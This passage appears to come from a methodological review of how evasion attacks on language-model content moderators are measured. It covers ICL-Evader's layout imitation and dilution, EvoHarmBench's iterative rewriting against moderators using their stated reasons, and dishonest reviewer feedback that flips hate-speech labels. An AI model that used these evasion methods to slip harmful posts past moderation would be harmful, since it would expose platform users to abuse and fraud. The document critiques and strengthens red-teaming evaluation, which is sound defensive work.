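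How much oddness readers tolerate in a post depends on what they want from it. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegal PDF, knowing that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and do not care as long as the content survives. Customers looking for illicit goods may be just as tolerant, but the target of an insult has no reason to search for it in a long block of text.

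### An automatic check for harmful intent

Jian and colleagues built a check of this kind into EvoHarmBench. A second language model compares each rewritten post with the original and scores how well the harmful intent has survived. Their measure, ASR@Readable, requires a score of at least 0.5:

ASR@Readable = posts that pass moderation and score at least 0.5 / all rewritten posts

A rewrite that evades the classifier by dropping its harmful message counts as a failed evasion, which is better than counting every changed prediction as a success. Despite its name, the measure tests only whether a model can detect the intent, not whether people can read the post.

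To validate the score, two annotators judged whether 438 rewritten posts that had passed moderation still conveyed their harmful intent. A supervisor made the final decision.

| Automatic score | Humans: intent kept | Humans: intent lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 228 | 44 | 272 |
| Below 0.5 | 128 | 38 | 166 |
| Total | 356 | 82 | 438 |

The humans judged 81.3% of the posts harmful. Measured against their decisions, the automatic score had a precision of 83.8% (228 / 272), a recall of 64.0% (228 / 356) and an accuracy of 60.7% (266 / 438). As Jian and colleagues acknowledge, calling every post harmful would have given an accuracy of 81.3%.

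The score hardly separates harmful posts from harmless ones. Humans found harmful intent in 83.8% of the high-scoring posts and 77.1% of the low-scoring ones. The difference is 6.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7.7, so it could be due to chance. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 may do little more than discard posts at random.

#### Is the measure a lower bound?

Jian and colleagues nevertheless describe ASR@Readable as a conservative lower bound on the success rate humans would find, because the score wrongly rejected 128 posts and wrongly accepted only 44. But they sampled equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring posts, and high-scoring posts are much more common in the full results. Wrong acceptances therefore matter more there than in the sample.

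Let R be the reported ASR@Readable, and let L be the share of all rewritten posts that passed moderation but scored below 0.5. If the percentages from the human check hold generally, the success rate according to humans is

H = 0.838R + 0.771L

R is a lower bound only if H is at least R, which requires L to be at least 0.21R. Because R and L cannot add up to more than 100%, L cannot be that large once R exceeds 82.7%.

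Four of the seven leading models have reported rates above that limit, from 82.8% to 88.8%. H could be at most 83.1% for the model at 88.8%, and would be between 67.3% and 82.5% at the seven-model average of 80.3%. That average would be a lower bound on H only if posts that passed moderation with a low score made up at least 16.8 of the remaining 19.7 percentage points.

The limit of 82.7% is uncertain by a few points, because the check was small and combined posts from tests of 13 moderation models. The counts are also inconsistent. Jian and colleagues describe sampling 20 high-scoring posts for each model, 260 in total, and then discarding any that had failed moderation, but the table contains 272. Rewriting still succeeds often by any of these calculations, but the claim of a lower bound is probably false for the models with the highest rates and unproven for the others.

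The human check may also have overestimated how many posts kept their harmful meaning. Annotators judged whether a post still conveyed the original harmful intent, so they probably knew what that intent was. Ordinary users see only the rewritten post, and some might not understand it.

### Language models as judges

EvoHarmBench uses the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to rewrite the posts and score their intent. A new rewriting strategy replaces the old one only if it improves a combined score for passing moderation and preserving intent. The process therefore favours rewrites that this model rates as harmful, but people might not see them as harmful.

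*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four language-model judges against human labels of chatbots' answers to harmful requests. Attackers had modified most of the requests to get around the chatbots' safeguards. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. On a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

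Changing the judges' thresholds would not have solved the problem. When a judge called JailJudge graded answers from Llama 3.1 8B, it gave a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adding more judges did not help much either. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong. One judge was 54% accurate overall, but only 17% accurate on answers that the other three had all mislabelled. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a label is correct.

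The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate came last after the correction. For EvoHarmBench, the same method gives 80.3% × 0.838 = 67.3%, which is the bottom of the range calculated above because the correction removes false successes without adding back the real ones that the judge missed.

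The results of *A Coin Flip for Safety* apply only partly to evasion tests. Its judges graded chatbots' answers rather than posts, and such answers often comply halfway with a request. The sample also included only answers that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful before people rated them. This filter removed most of the obvious refusals, which the four judges would probably have labelled correctly, so their accuracy should be higher on an unfiltered set. The composition of the full sample is also unclear, because the paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but describes them as 78% and 22%. The balanced subset avoids that problem.

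When researchers use a model to judge whether an altered text's original label still applies, the judge may misclassify the same disguised post that evaded the moderation model, and mark the harmful intent as gone when people can still see it. Some of the 128 posts that EvoHarmBench's score wrongly rejected may be examples. ICL-Evader's recall drops do not depend on a model judge.

### A protocol for human checks

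Earlier studies have used most of the parts of a good human check. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had one group of crowd workers rate the sentiment of film reviews and another rate how natural they sounded. The workers also rated 170 unaltered reviews as a baseline. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared people's accuracy on altered and original IMDB reviews and found it only 2% lower on the altered ones. Some of the text pairs that workers rated for similarity were identical, which showed how reliable the ratings were.

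For a study like ICL-Evader, the check could work as follows:

1. For each task and manipulation, randomly draw 200 altered texts that the classifier caught when clean but then missed, and 100 that it still caught. With 200 texts, the margin of error is at most 7 points. For each task, add 100 unaltered target-class texts as controls and 100 harmless ones, so that raters do not assume that everything is toxic.
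2. Shuffle the texts and display them as users would see them, with any formatting applied. Hide the original label and the classifier's verdict, and never show one rater two versions of the same text.
3. Have five people answer the question that the dataset's original labellers answered, with "cannot tell" as an option. For sentiment, ask about the text as a whole and then, separately, whether any part of it is negative.
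4. Test comprehension by asking raters to state in their own words what the post offers or whom it insults. Illicit advertisements need raters who know the language and its slang.
5. Show a separate group the original and altered versions side by side, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Include some identical pairs.
6. Before seeing any ratings, decide what majority is needed and how to treat neutral and "cannot tell" answers. Publish the individual ratings so that others can apply a different rule.

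With the ratings, we can then answer two separate questions. Suppose a classifier catches 442 toxic posts before they are altered. After alteration, it misses 300 and still catches 142, so the uncorrected flip rate is 300 / 442 = 67.9%. Raters find that 225 of the 300 missed posts (75%) and 135 of the 142 caught posts (95%) are still toxic.

The attacker's success rate is 225 / 442 = 50.9%, counting posts that lost their toxic content as failed attempts. The classifier's failure rate is 225 / (225 + 135) = 62.5%, counting only posts that are still toxic, because the others don't test whether it detects toxicity. Researchers need the first rate to compare attacks and the second to compare classifiers. Calculating the second also requires ratings of the posts that the classifier still caught, which Asthana and colleagues could not provide because they kept only successful attacks.

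Such a check is affordable. Asthana and colleagues paid about $3,200 for roughly 29,700 ratings. Steps 1 to 3 would need at most 16,500 ratings to cover ICL-Evader's three tasks and three families of manipulation, or about $1,800 at the same price per rating. Long diluted texts, the comprehension test, the side-by-side comparison and raters who can read Chinese advertisements would add to the cost.

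## How much the attacker may know and try

An attack's success rate applies to one classifier and one attacker, with stated limits on what the attacker may know and try. The same classifier may miss a tenth of the posts from an attacker who has to guess what it accepts, but most of the posts from one who can see its decisions and revise. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the attacker's constraints, resources and information along with the definition of success.

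Attackers get most of their information from queries. A query is one text sent to the classifier and one answer received.

| Allowance | What the attacker gets | A comparable real situation |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | No answers from the target | A spammer whose account closes after the first removal |
| Substitute model | Unlimited answers from a different classifier | Practising at home on a downloadable model |
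| Limited queries | A fixed number of the target's labels, sometimes with confidence scores | Posting a few variants to see which stay up |
| Repeated feedback | The target's decision and its reasons after each revision | Resubmitting to a platform that explains its removals |

Some studies go further and give the attacker the model's weights. At the other end of the range, He and colleagues adopt the first allowance for their own manipulations and permit a substitute model mainly to compare them with older methods.

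An allowance also sets how much of the text the attacker may change and how many attempts count towards one success. The number of attempts can matter more than the attacker's skill. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study and sent each one, unaltered, to the chatbot Llama 2 7B 50 times, using settings that made its answers vary widely. At least one of the 50 answers counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best purpose-built jailbreak in the earlier study scored 88% on the same model, although the two studies used different judges.

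If a classifier always gives the same text the same label, as the one in ICL-Evader does, an evader has to change a post before resubmitting it. A fair baseline for a sophisticated evasion method would therefore submit as many versions as the method does, each altered in a simple, random way.

### What a query costs

In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) counted the queries that three older attack methods needed. The targets were BERT and four similar models, all much smaller than today's language models and already trained to classify film reviews. The table gives the range of query counts across the five models.

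| Type of change | Texts misclassified | Words changed per text | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free replacement of words | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| Changes to characters | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |
| Replacement from a fixed list | 10–40% | about 1 | about 2 |

Every misclassification rate is a multiple of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten texts. If so, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100% for a rate of 100%, and from 24% to 76% for a rate of 50%. Query counts differ so much between methods that ranking the methods by query count is more reliable than the exact success rates.

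Dividing queries per attempt by the success rate gives roughly the number of queries needed per evading text, if failed attempts use as many queries as successful ones. Against BERT, this is about 5 queries for the fixed list, 135 for free replacement and 762 for character changes. An advertiser with a hundred interchangeable advertisements might prefer the fixed list, even though 60 of them would fail. Someone who wants a particular insult to reach a particular person would need a method that rarely fails.

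Vitorino and colleagues doubt that an attacker could send hundreds of similar queries to a deployed system unnoticed. Later researchers have limited the number of queries in advance. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) allowed 100 queries per text, each returning only the label. They compared eight word-substitution methods on 1,000 texts from each dataset. On SST-2, the best method succeeded on 54.6% of texts against Google's Gemma 3 and 52.6% against Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B, both prompted without examples. Against a fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model, it succeeded on 29.6%.

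The choice of classifier mattered more here than the choice of method. All eight methods had success rates between 24.5% and 29.6% against the fine-tuned Qwen model, and between 37.0% and 52.6% against the prompted one. On Yelp reviews, the best method's success rate fell to 39.8% against Gemma, 16.1% against the prompted Qwen model and 3.9% against the fine-tuned one. Yelp reviews are longer than SST-2's sentences, so 100 queries probably cover a smaller share of the possible changes.

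### What the comparison with older attacks proves

The four older methods that He and colleagues used for comparison normally query the target, but here they could query only a substitute, with no limit on the number of queries. For each task, He and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT as the substitute, which labelled between 90.9% and 94.8% of the test texts correctly. He and colleagues then gave the altered texts to the 32-shot Llama classifier.

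He and colleagues tried seven variants of the methods, with limits of 1 to 16 changes per text. At best, the attacks lowered recall by only about 8 to 12 points. They conclude, correctly, that under these constraints traditional attacks are ineffective against in-context classifiers. Alterations developed on a fine-tuned BERT seldom fooled an in-context Llama classifier, but the experiment did not test how well that classifier would resist the same methods if they could query it.

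An earlier study, *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024), ran two of the same methods, and a third, directly against an in-context classifier. The classifier was Llama 2 7B with eight demonstrations, and its accuracy on unaltered SST-2 sentences was 92.7%. The three methods cut that by a relative 37.3%, 43.7% and 68.4%, to about 58%, 52% and 29%.

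| Study | Classifier on SST-2 | Feedback from the target | Result for older kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 demonstrations | None, but unlimited practice on a substitute | Relative recall drop of at most 13% |
| Liang and colleagues | Gemma 3, no demonstrations | 100 labels per text | Success on 49.2–54.6% of texts |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, no demonstrations | 100 labels per text | Success on 37.0–52.6% of texts |
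| Yu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 8 demonstrations | Attacks run on the classifier itself | Relative accuracy loss of 37.3–68.4% |

These studies used different models, prompts and measures, so feedback may not account for the whole gap between the first row and the others. Many of the successes may also be false, since only 43% of one such method's successes on SST-2 kept their original label in the human ratings described earlier. Even so, the table is strong evidence that ICL-Evader's comparison does not prove that in-context classifiers resist changes to words and characters.

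The prompt can also change the result, even when the attack and the model stay the same. When Yu and colleagues chose demonstrations that were similar in meaning to the new text, the three relative losses fell to 33.0%, 33.0% and 56.3%.

The comparison also allowed the methods changes of different sizes. The older methods could make at most 16 small changes, whereas dilution surrounds a text with many other texts. A platform's limit on post length would hinder dilution but barely affect the older methods.

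#### Was ICL-Evader's attacker really without queries?

Each altered text in *ICL-Evader* follows a fixed recipe, and an attacker can produce it without querying the target. But the researchers chose the recipe by testing many settings against the Llama classifier, including 96 per task for false label statements alone.

The researchers also used the target's answers to choose the harmless texts that layout imitation adds, leaving out any that the Llama classifier had wrongly flagged. An attacker with no access to the classifier could not know which texts to leave out. Excluding them departs from the stated rule, though it probably made little difference because the classifier flagged only 6% to 13% of harmless texts.

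The Llama figures therefore describe an attacker who already knows which setting works on that classifier. Such an attacker could exist, since people share successful tricks and the model is free to download. The DeepSeek V3.1 figures come closer to a real no-query test because they use the settings that worked on Llama. Layout imitation still removed about 90% or more of DeepSeek's recall on every task, so that family of attacks works without feedback from the target. False label statements lost most of their effect against DeepSeek on toxicity and sentiment.

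### Average, best and held-out results

The effect of choosing the best setting is clearest for layout imitation. He and colleagues tested eight versions of it, differing only in incidental wording and punctuation, on each task. The table gives the relative recall drop for Llama.

| Task | Weakest version | Average of eight | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
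| Sentiment | 65.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Illicit promotion | 17.9% | 71.2% | 100% |

On illicit promotion, the classifier still caught about 79% of the advertisements altered with the weakest version of the attack and none of those altered with the strongest. He et al. describe the attack as insensitive to these details. That holds for toxicity and nearly holds for sentiment, but on illicit promotion the classifier kept about half its original recall or more against three of the eight versions, and almost a third of it against another.

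One experiment can yield several success rates. In a made-up example, someone alters five toxic posts in three ways, and the classifier catches or misses each version.

| Post | Alteration A | Alteration B | Alteration C | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | caught | caught | yes |
| 2 | missed | missed | caught | yes |
| 3 | missed | caught | caught | yes |
| 4 | caught | missed | caught | yes |
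| 5 | caught | caught | caught | no |
| Success | 60% | 40% | 0% | 80% |

The average over the three alterations is 33%, the best single alteration succeeds on 60% of posts, and an attacker who could pick the right alteration for each post would succeed on 80%. Write m(a, x) = 1 if the classifier misses post x after alteration a, and 0 if it catches it. The three rates are then

average = mean over a and x of m(a, x)

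best single alteration = max over a of [mean over x of m(a, x)]

best for each post = mean over x of [max over a of m(a, x)]

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the last of these as the vulnerability to an attacker who adapts to every input, and treats it as an upper bound. On the same posts and alterations, the average result cannot exceed the result for the best single alteration, which cannot exceed the result of choosing the best alteration for each post.

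Each rate suits a different attacker. The average applies to someone who picks an alteration blindly, provided the tested alterations resemble those people would pick. The rate for the best single alteration applies to someone who has learned, from experience or from others, what usually works. The ceiling applies to someone with enough queries to try every alteration on every post. A platform can also use the ceiling to see the worst these alterations could do.

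The best of many results is also partly due to luck. If 96 settings all had a true success rate of 50% and a researcher tested each on a separate sample of 500 texts, the best would score about 55.6% on average. Testing all the settings on the same texts usually reduces this effect, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together. Luck of this size cannot explain a range from 17.9% to 100%, so the versions of layout imitation must differ in strength.

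To remove the luck, researchers can choose the setting on one group of texts and measure it on another, in a held-out test. The result estimates how well a known trick will work on new posts. It does not show whether a real attacker would have known the trick, so the average and the range are also worth reporting.

### EvoHarmBench's attacker

Jian and colleagues gave the attacker far more feedback. They grouped their 5,002 posts, about 1,000 for each of five kinds of violation, into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings.

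A language model rewrites all the posts in a cluster using one shared strategy. The moderator under test, also a language model, passes or blocks each rewrite and gives its reason. The rewriting model then scores how well each rewrite preserves the harmful intent, reviews the failures and proposes a new strategy. The score for a strategy is

score = mean over the cluster of (b × c)

where b is 1 if the post passes moderation and 0 otherwise, and c is the intent score between 0 and 1. A new strategy replaces the current one only if it scores higher. After 12 rounds, the attacker has seen roughly a dozen decisions on each post and up to about 300 on each cluster, all with reasons.

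This attacker falls between two of the rates defined above because it adapts to each cluster but not to each post. It is also better informed than most people who post on platforms. A spammer might learn that a post was removed, but would seldom receive a written explanation for each of 300 attempts.

#### Results by model and category

The first column of figures gives the share of unaltered posts that each of seven leading models missed, and the second gives the share of rewrites that succeeded after 12 rounds. To succeed, a rewrite had to pass moderation and, in the rewriting model's judgment, keep its harmful intent. Increases are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

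| Moderator | Unaltered | After 12 rounds | Increase | Pornography | Abuse | Spam | Gambling and fraud | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 41.4 | 78.9 | 46.8 | 65.8 | 97.7 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 36.9 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 94.3 | 48.3 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 43.3 | 93.2 | 62.2 | 86.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 |
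| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 45.8 | 94.8 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 97.6 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 44.9 | 96.7 | 71.1 | 86.8 | 95.1 | 82.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 45.5 | 98.5 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 | 42.0 | 91.7 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 89.8 | 82.2 |

GPT-5.5's miss rate on unaltered posts was 5.4 percentage points lower than Gemini's, but after adaptation the two rates were almost equal. The attacker's success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, so an attacker limited to fewer rounds might achieve much of the same effect.

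The other six moderators were small downloadable models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each in its original form and after extra training on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. Attack success rates against them ranged from 89.1% to 92.5% and averaged 91.2%. The extra training lowered the success rate by 3.1 points for Qwen3-4B and raised it slightly for the other two. Jian and colleagues give no results on unaltered posts for these models, so it is unknown how much the rewriting contributed.

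Against the leading models, rewriting succeeded on average for 89.8% of gambling and fraud posts and 62.5% of abusive ones. The gap was 51 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but only 12 for GLM 5.1. Jian and colleagues suggest that subjects with a rich coded vocabulary offer more room for evasion. That is plausible, but they do not report how many unaltered posts the models missed in each category, so part of the gap may have existed before rewriting. Against the small models, the averages were closer, at 99.7% for gambling and fraud and 95.3% for abuse.

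A separate list of the ten most vulnerable clusters does include results on unaltered posts. In a cluster that promoted gambling platforms, the moderators caught every unaltered post, but 85.7% of the rewrites succeeded. However, the list conflicts with the main results, because its highest figure for a pornography cluster is 88.0%, which is below the 91.7% average for all 54 pornography clusters. The list may come from a different set of runs.

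#### What happens with a different rewriting model

Jian and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for the rewriting in the main tests. They repeated the test against Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models doing the rewriting.

| Rewriting model | Success against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts before any rewriting. Rewriting them with Qwen3-32B raised that rate by less than 3 points, and an attacker who relied on GPT-5.5 would have done better to submit the originals. GPT-5.5 refused, added warnings or produced an acceptable text in 79.5% of cases. About 60% of its remaining rewrites succeeded, so its low score is due more to those responses than to a lack of ability.

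Substituting the model changed more than the rewriting, because the same model also devised the strategies and judged whether the harmful intent had survived. A stricter judge would lower the success rate even if the rewrites were equally good. Using one fixed judge for all three models would separate the effect of the judge from that of the rewrites. The 80.3% average applies to attackers with a capable and compliant rewriting model and would be a poor estimate for attackers in general.

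#### Reusing the rewrites against another moderator

Jian and colleagues also took 1,000 final rewrites developed against one moderator and submitted them unchanged to another. This corresponds to the substitute-model allowance. The last column subtracts the second moderator's miss rate on the full set of unaltered posts.

| Developed against | Submitted to | Success | Gain over unaltered posts |
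|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 14.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.4% | 18.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9% | 15.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 21.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5% | 16.3 points |

Jian and colleagues divide each success rate by the rate against the original moderator and find that 66% to 73% carries over. But that calculation includes posts that the second moderator would have missed even without rewriting. Practice on another model raised the success rate above that for unaltered posts by about two fifths to half as much as direct feedback did. These gains are approximate because the 1,000 posts in each sample may have been easier or harder than the full set.

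#### Selecting and scoring on the same posts

Jian and colleagues chose each strategy by its score on a cluster and reported its success on the same cluster. Each cluster has at most 25 posts, so luck can inflate the chosen strategy's score. If 13 strategies each had a true success rate of 80% and their results were independent, the best would score about 92% on 25 posts. Averaging over 229 clusters would not remove this bias, because the selection favours lucky results in every cluster. The real bias is probably smaller, since the strategies share the same posts and some are truly better than others.

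Whether this is a fault depends on the claim. The reported rate is the right one for an attacker who wants to publish these particular posts and can keep revising until they pass, because that attacker benefits from luck as much as from skill. But Jian and colleagues present the strategies as reusable patterns, and testing that claim requires posts that played no part in the selection. They could develop each strategy on 15 posts from a cluster and score it on the other ten.

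The researchers repeated the whole procedure three times on 20 clusters, using the three small models in their original form. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.8 points, so the procedure gives stable results. But every run used the same posts for selection and scoring, so any bias would recur each time. The choice of clusters made a larger difference, with success against DeepSeek-V2-Lite at about 82% on these 20 and 90.6% on the full set.

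## What the miss rate leaves out: false alarms, confidence and prevalence

Evaders want to get posts past a classifier, but other attackers might want it to flag posts that it should pass, for example to get a rival's advertisements or an opponent's comments removed. Recall alone cannot reveal such an attack, because it is calculated only from texts in the target class.

### Attacks that cause false alarms

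In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked four guard models, which screen requests to image-reading chatbots. They made imperceptible changes to harmless images, and the models flagged the images as unsafe in 78% to 84% of attempts.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, studied false alarms in hate speech moderation. In their test, a language model labels a post, a reviewer comments on the label, and the model decides again. A dishonest reviewer can use this feedback to push the model to pass a hateful post ("whitewashing") or flag a normal one ("smearing"), without changing the post.

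The posts came from two collections. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has 44,671 posts involving stereotypes and social bias, 20,013 of them hateful. The Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) has 19,133 texts, 5,842 of them hateful, and focuses on hate that is implied rather than stated. Lu and colleagues mainly tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5 and two small downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B. They also tested others, including Claude-4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

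After its first judgement, each model received invented feedback from a supposed reviewer who argued for the wrong label. The reviewer simply disagreed, gave a misleading explanation, applied a distorted rule about what counts as hateful, or combined the explanation and the rule. The table gives the percentage of posts labelled correctly before and after the combined feedback.

| Model | Dataset | All posts | Hateful posts | Normal posts |
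|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | SBIC | 83.9 → 63.4 | 77.7 → 56.1 | 90.1 → 70.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | IHC | 76.2 → 52.7 | 75.7 → 60.5 | 76.8 → 44.9 |
| Gemini-2.5 | SBIC | 84.8 → 51.6 | 89.3 → 64.2 | 80.2 → 38.9 |
| Gemini-2.5 | IHC | 76.5 → 42.4 | 86.0 → 60.7 | 66.9 → 24.0 |

The false positive rate is one minus the accuracy on normal posts, so on IHC it rose from 23% to 55% for GPT-5.1 and from 33% to 76% for Gemini. Gemini did even worse when it received only the distorted rule, with an overall accuracy of 43.7% on SBIC and 32.4% on IHC. Accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the feedback always contradicts the right answer.

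Averaged over the four main models, the combined feedback lowered accuracy on IHC by a relative 69.7% on normal posts and 23.1% on hateful ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that these models are easier to push towards false alarms than towards misses. The gap is smaller in percentage points, with average losses of 41.0 on normal posts and 20.0 on hateful ones, because some models started with low accuracy on normal posts. Qwen3-8B lost slightly more points on hateful posts (36.6) than on normal ones (33.7), but its relative loss was far greater on normal posts because it had initially labelled only 35.8% of them correctly.

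Other models were more easily made to miss hateful posts than to raise false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on hateful IHC posts fell from 88.2% to 0.7%. A platform would therefore have to test its own model for both kinds of error.

Ignoring reviewers would prevent this attack, but honest feedback is useful. With combined feedback on SBIC, Qwen3-8B was right 97.3% of the time when the reviewer argued for the correct label and 22.3% when the reviewer argued for the wrong one. Without feedback, it was right 75.9% of the time. If s is the share of feedback that is wrong, feedback does more harm than good once

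97.3(1 − s) + 22.3s < 75.9

which happens when s exceeds about 29%. Lu and colleagues' attack figures describe the extreme case in which every post receives wrong feedback.

Lu and colleagues also tested a second round of feedback. After GPT-5.1 had responded to one false argument, a different one lowered its accuracy by a further 18.3% on average. But a neutral request to reconsider, with no new argument, also lowered it by 9% to 14%, so perhaps half or more of the second-round loss came from asking again. They could detect this only because they included the neutral request as a control.

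### Correct labels that become less certain

An attack can make a model less sure of a label without changing it. To measure this, Lu and colleagues took posts that a model had first labelled correctly and recorded the probability it gave to the correct label before and after the feedback. They sorted the results into three outcomes:

- **Flipped:** the new label is wrong.
- **Drifted:** the label is still correct, but its probability has changed by more than 0.15.
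- **Stable:** the label is still correct, and its probability has changed by 0.15 or less.

The main analysis covers only Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B. The table gives averages over the two models and all four kinds of feedback.

| Dataset | Direction of the attack | Flipped | Drifted | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Hateful posts passed | 20.5% | 5.2% | 74.3% |
| SBIC | Normal posts flagged | 57.0% | 4.8% | 38.2% |
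| IHC | Hateful posts passed | 13.9% | 5.0% | 81.2% |
| IHC | Normal posts flagged | 67.3% | 5.8% | 26.9% |

Lu and colleagues argue that the flip rate understates the damage. The understatement is small for these two models, since only about one post in twenty drifted, but larger for Llama-3.1-8B. When the reviewer simply disagreed about hateful IHC posts, 79.0% flipped, 19.8% drifted and 1.2% remained stable, so nearly all the labels that didn't flip had become much less certain.

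The cutoff of 0.15 is somewhat arbitrary. A post whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 counts as drifted but is still far from flipping, while one that falls from 0.64 to 0.52 counts as stable although it has almost flipped. The definition also counts large increases in confidence as drift, though these must be rare on IHC, where the average probability was already about 0.97.

How much drift matters depends on the platform's threshold. Suppose a platform removes posts automatically when the probability of "toxic" is at least 0.9 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator. If an alteration lowers a post's probability from 0.97 to 0.75, the post still counts as caught in an ordinary evasion test, but a moderator now has to review it. On a platform with no human review and a threshold of 0.9, the post stays up.

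#### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A platform that can adjust its threshold can usually recover some recall by accepting more false alarms. Here are invented results for one classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmless posts flagged | Clean recall | Recall after alteration | Recall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 5% | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
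| 0.9 | 1% | 80% | 5% | 75 points |

The same alteration lowers recall by 15, 60 or 75 points, depending on the threshold. A study that reports only the 60-point drop would overstate the attack's effect for a platform that can tolerate many false alarms and understate it for one that cannot.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing an acceptable false positive rate, such as 1%, and finding the lowest threshold that keeps the classifier at or below that rate on clean harmless texts. They then use that threshold to measure recall on both the clean and the altered target-class texts. Using the same false positive limit also makes comparisons fairer between models that would otherwise flag harmless texts at different rates, as Llama and DeepSeek did in *ICL-Evader*'s illicit-promotion test.

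*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) shows how misleading recall can be on its own. In tests on Mastodon, a decentralised social network, its classifier had a recall of 88.3% and a false positive rate of 20.3% when given demonstrations from public datasets. With demonstrations from Mastodon and a written reason for each label, recall fell to 80.0% and the false positive rate to 1.9%. The first version caught more harmful posts but flagged more than ten times as many harmless ones.

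It takes many harmless texts to set a low false positive rate accurately. If a classifier flags 5 of 500, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%. With 10,000 harmless texts and the same measured rate, the interval would extend about 0.2 percentage points either way.

### When harmful posts are rare

The false positive rate a platform can tolerate depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that belong to the target class. In *ICL-Evader*'s toxicity test, where half the texts were toxic, the Llama classifier had a recall of 0.884 and a false positive rate of 0.076. Suppose a platform runs it on 100,000 posts, of which 1% are toxic.

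| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 884 | 116 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 7,524 | 91,476 | 99,000 |

Precision was 92% on the balanced test but is only 10.5% here, because 884 of the 8,408 flagged posts are toxic. Accuracy is 92.4%, and would fall only to 91.5% if every toxic post evaded the classifier.

Usually only some people will alter their posts. Let π be the prevalence, R the recall on clean texts, A the recall on altered texts, F the false positive rate, and q the share of target-class posts that people alter. The classifier's overall recall is then

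R′ = (1 − q)R + qA = R − q(R − A)

so the measured recall drop, R − A, counts only in proportion to q. The other two measures are

accuracy = πR′ + (1 − π)(1 − F)

precision = πR′ / (πR′ + (1 − π)F)

In the following table, altered posts always evade the classifier (A = 0).

| Share of toxic posts altered | Toxic posts caught | Recall | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 884 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 10.5% |
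| 10% | 796 | 79.6% | 92.3% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 442 | 44.2% | 91.9% | 5.5% |
| All | 0 | 0% | 91.5% | 0% |

If one toxic post in ten is altered and every altered post evades the classifier, recall falls by 8.8 percentage points, but the number of toxic posts that get through rises from 116 to 204. Accuracy falls by less than 0.1 points, so someone monitoring it would hardly notice.

The formula assumes that the altered posts would have been as easy to catch as the others. But people may be more likely to alter posts that the platform would otherwise block. If the classifier would have caught all of the altered tenth without the changes, overall recall would fall to 78.4% instead of 79.6%. If it would have missed them all, recall would not fall.

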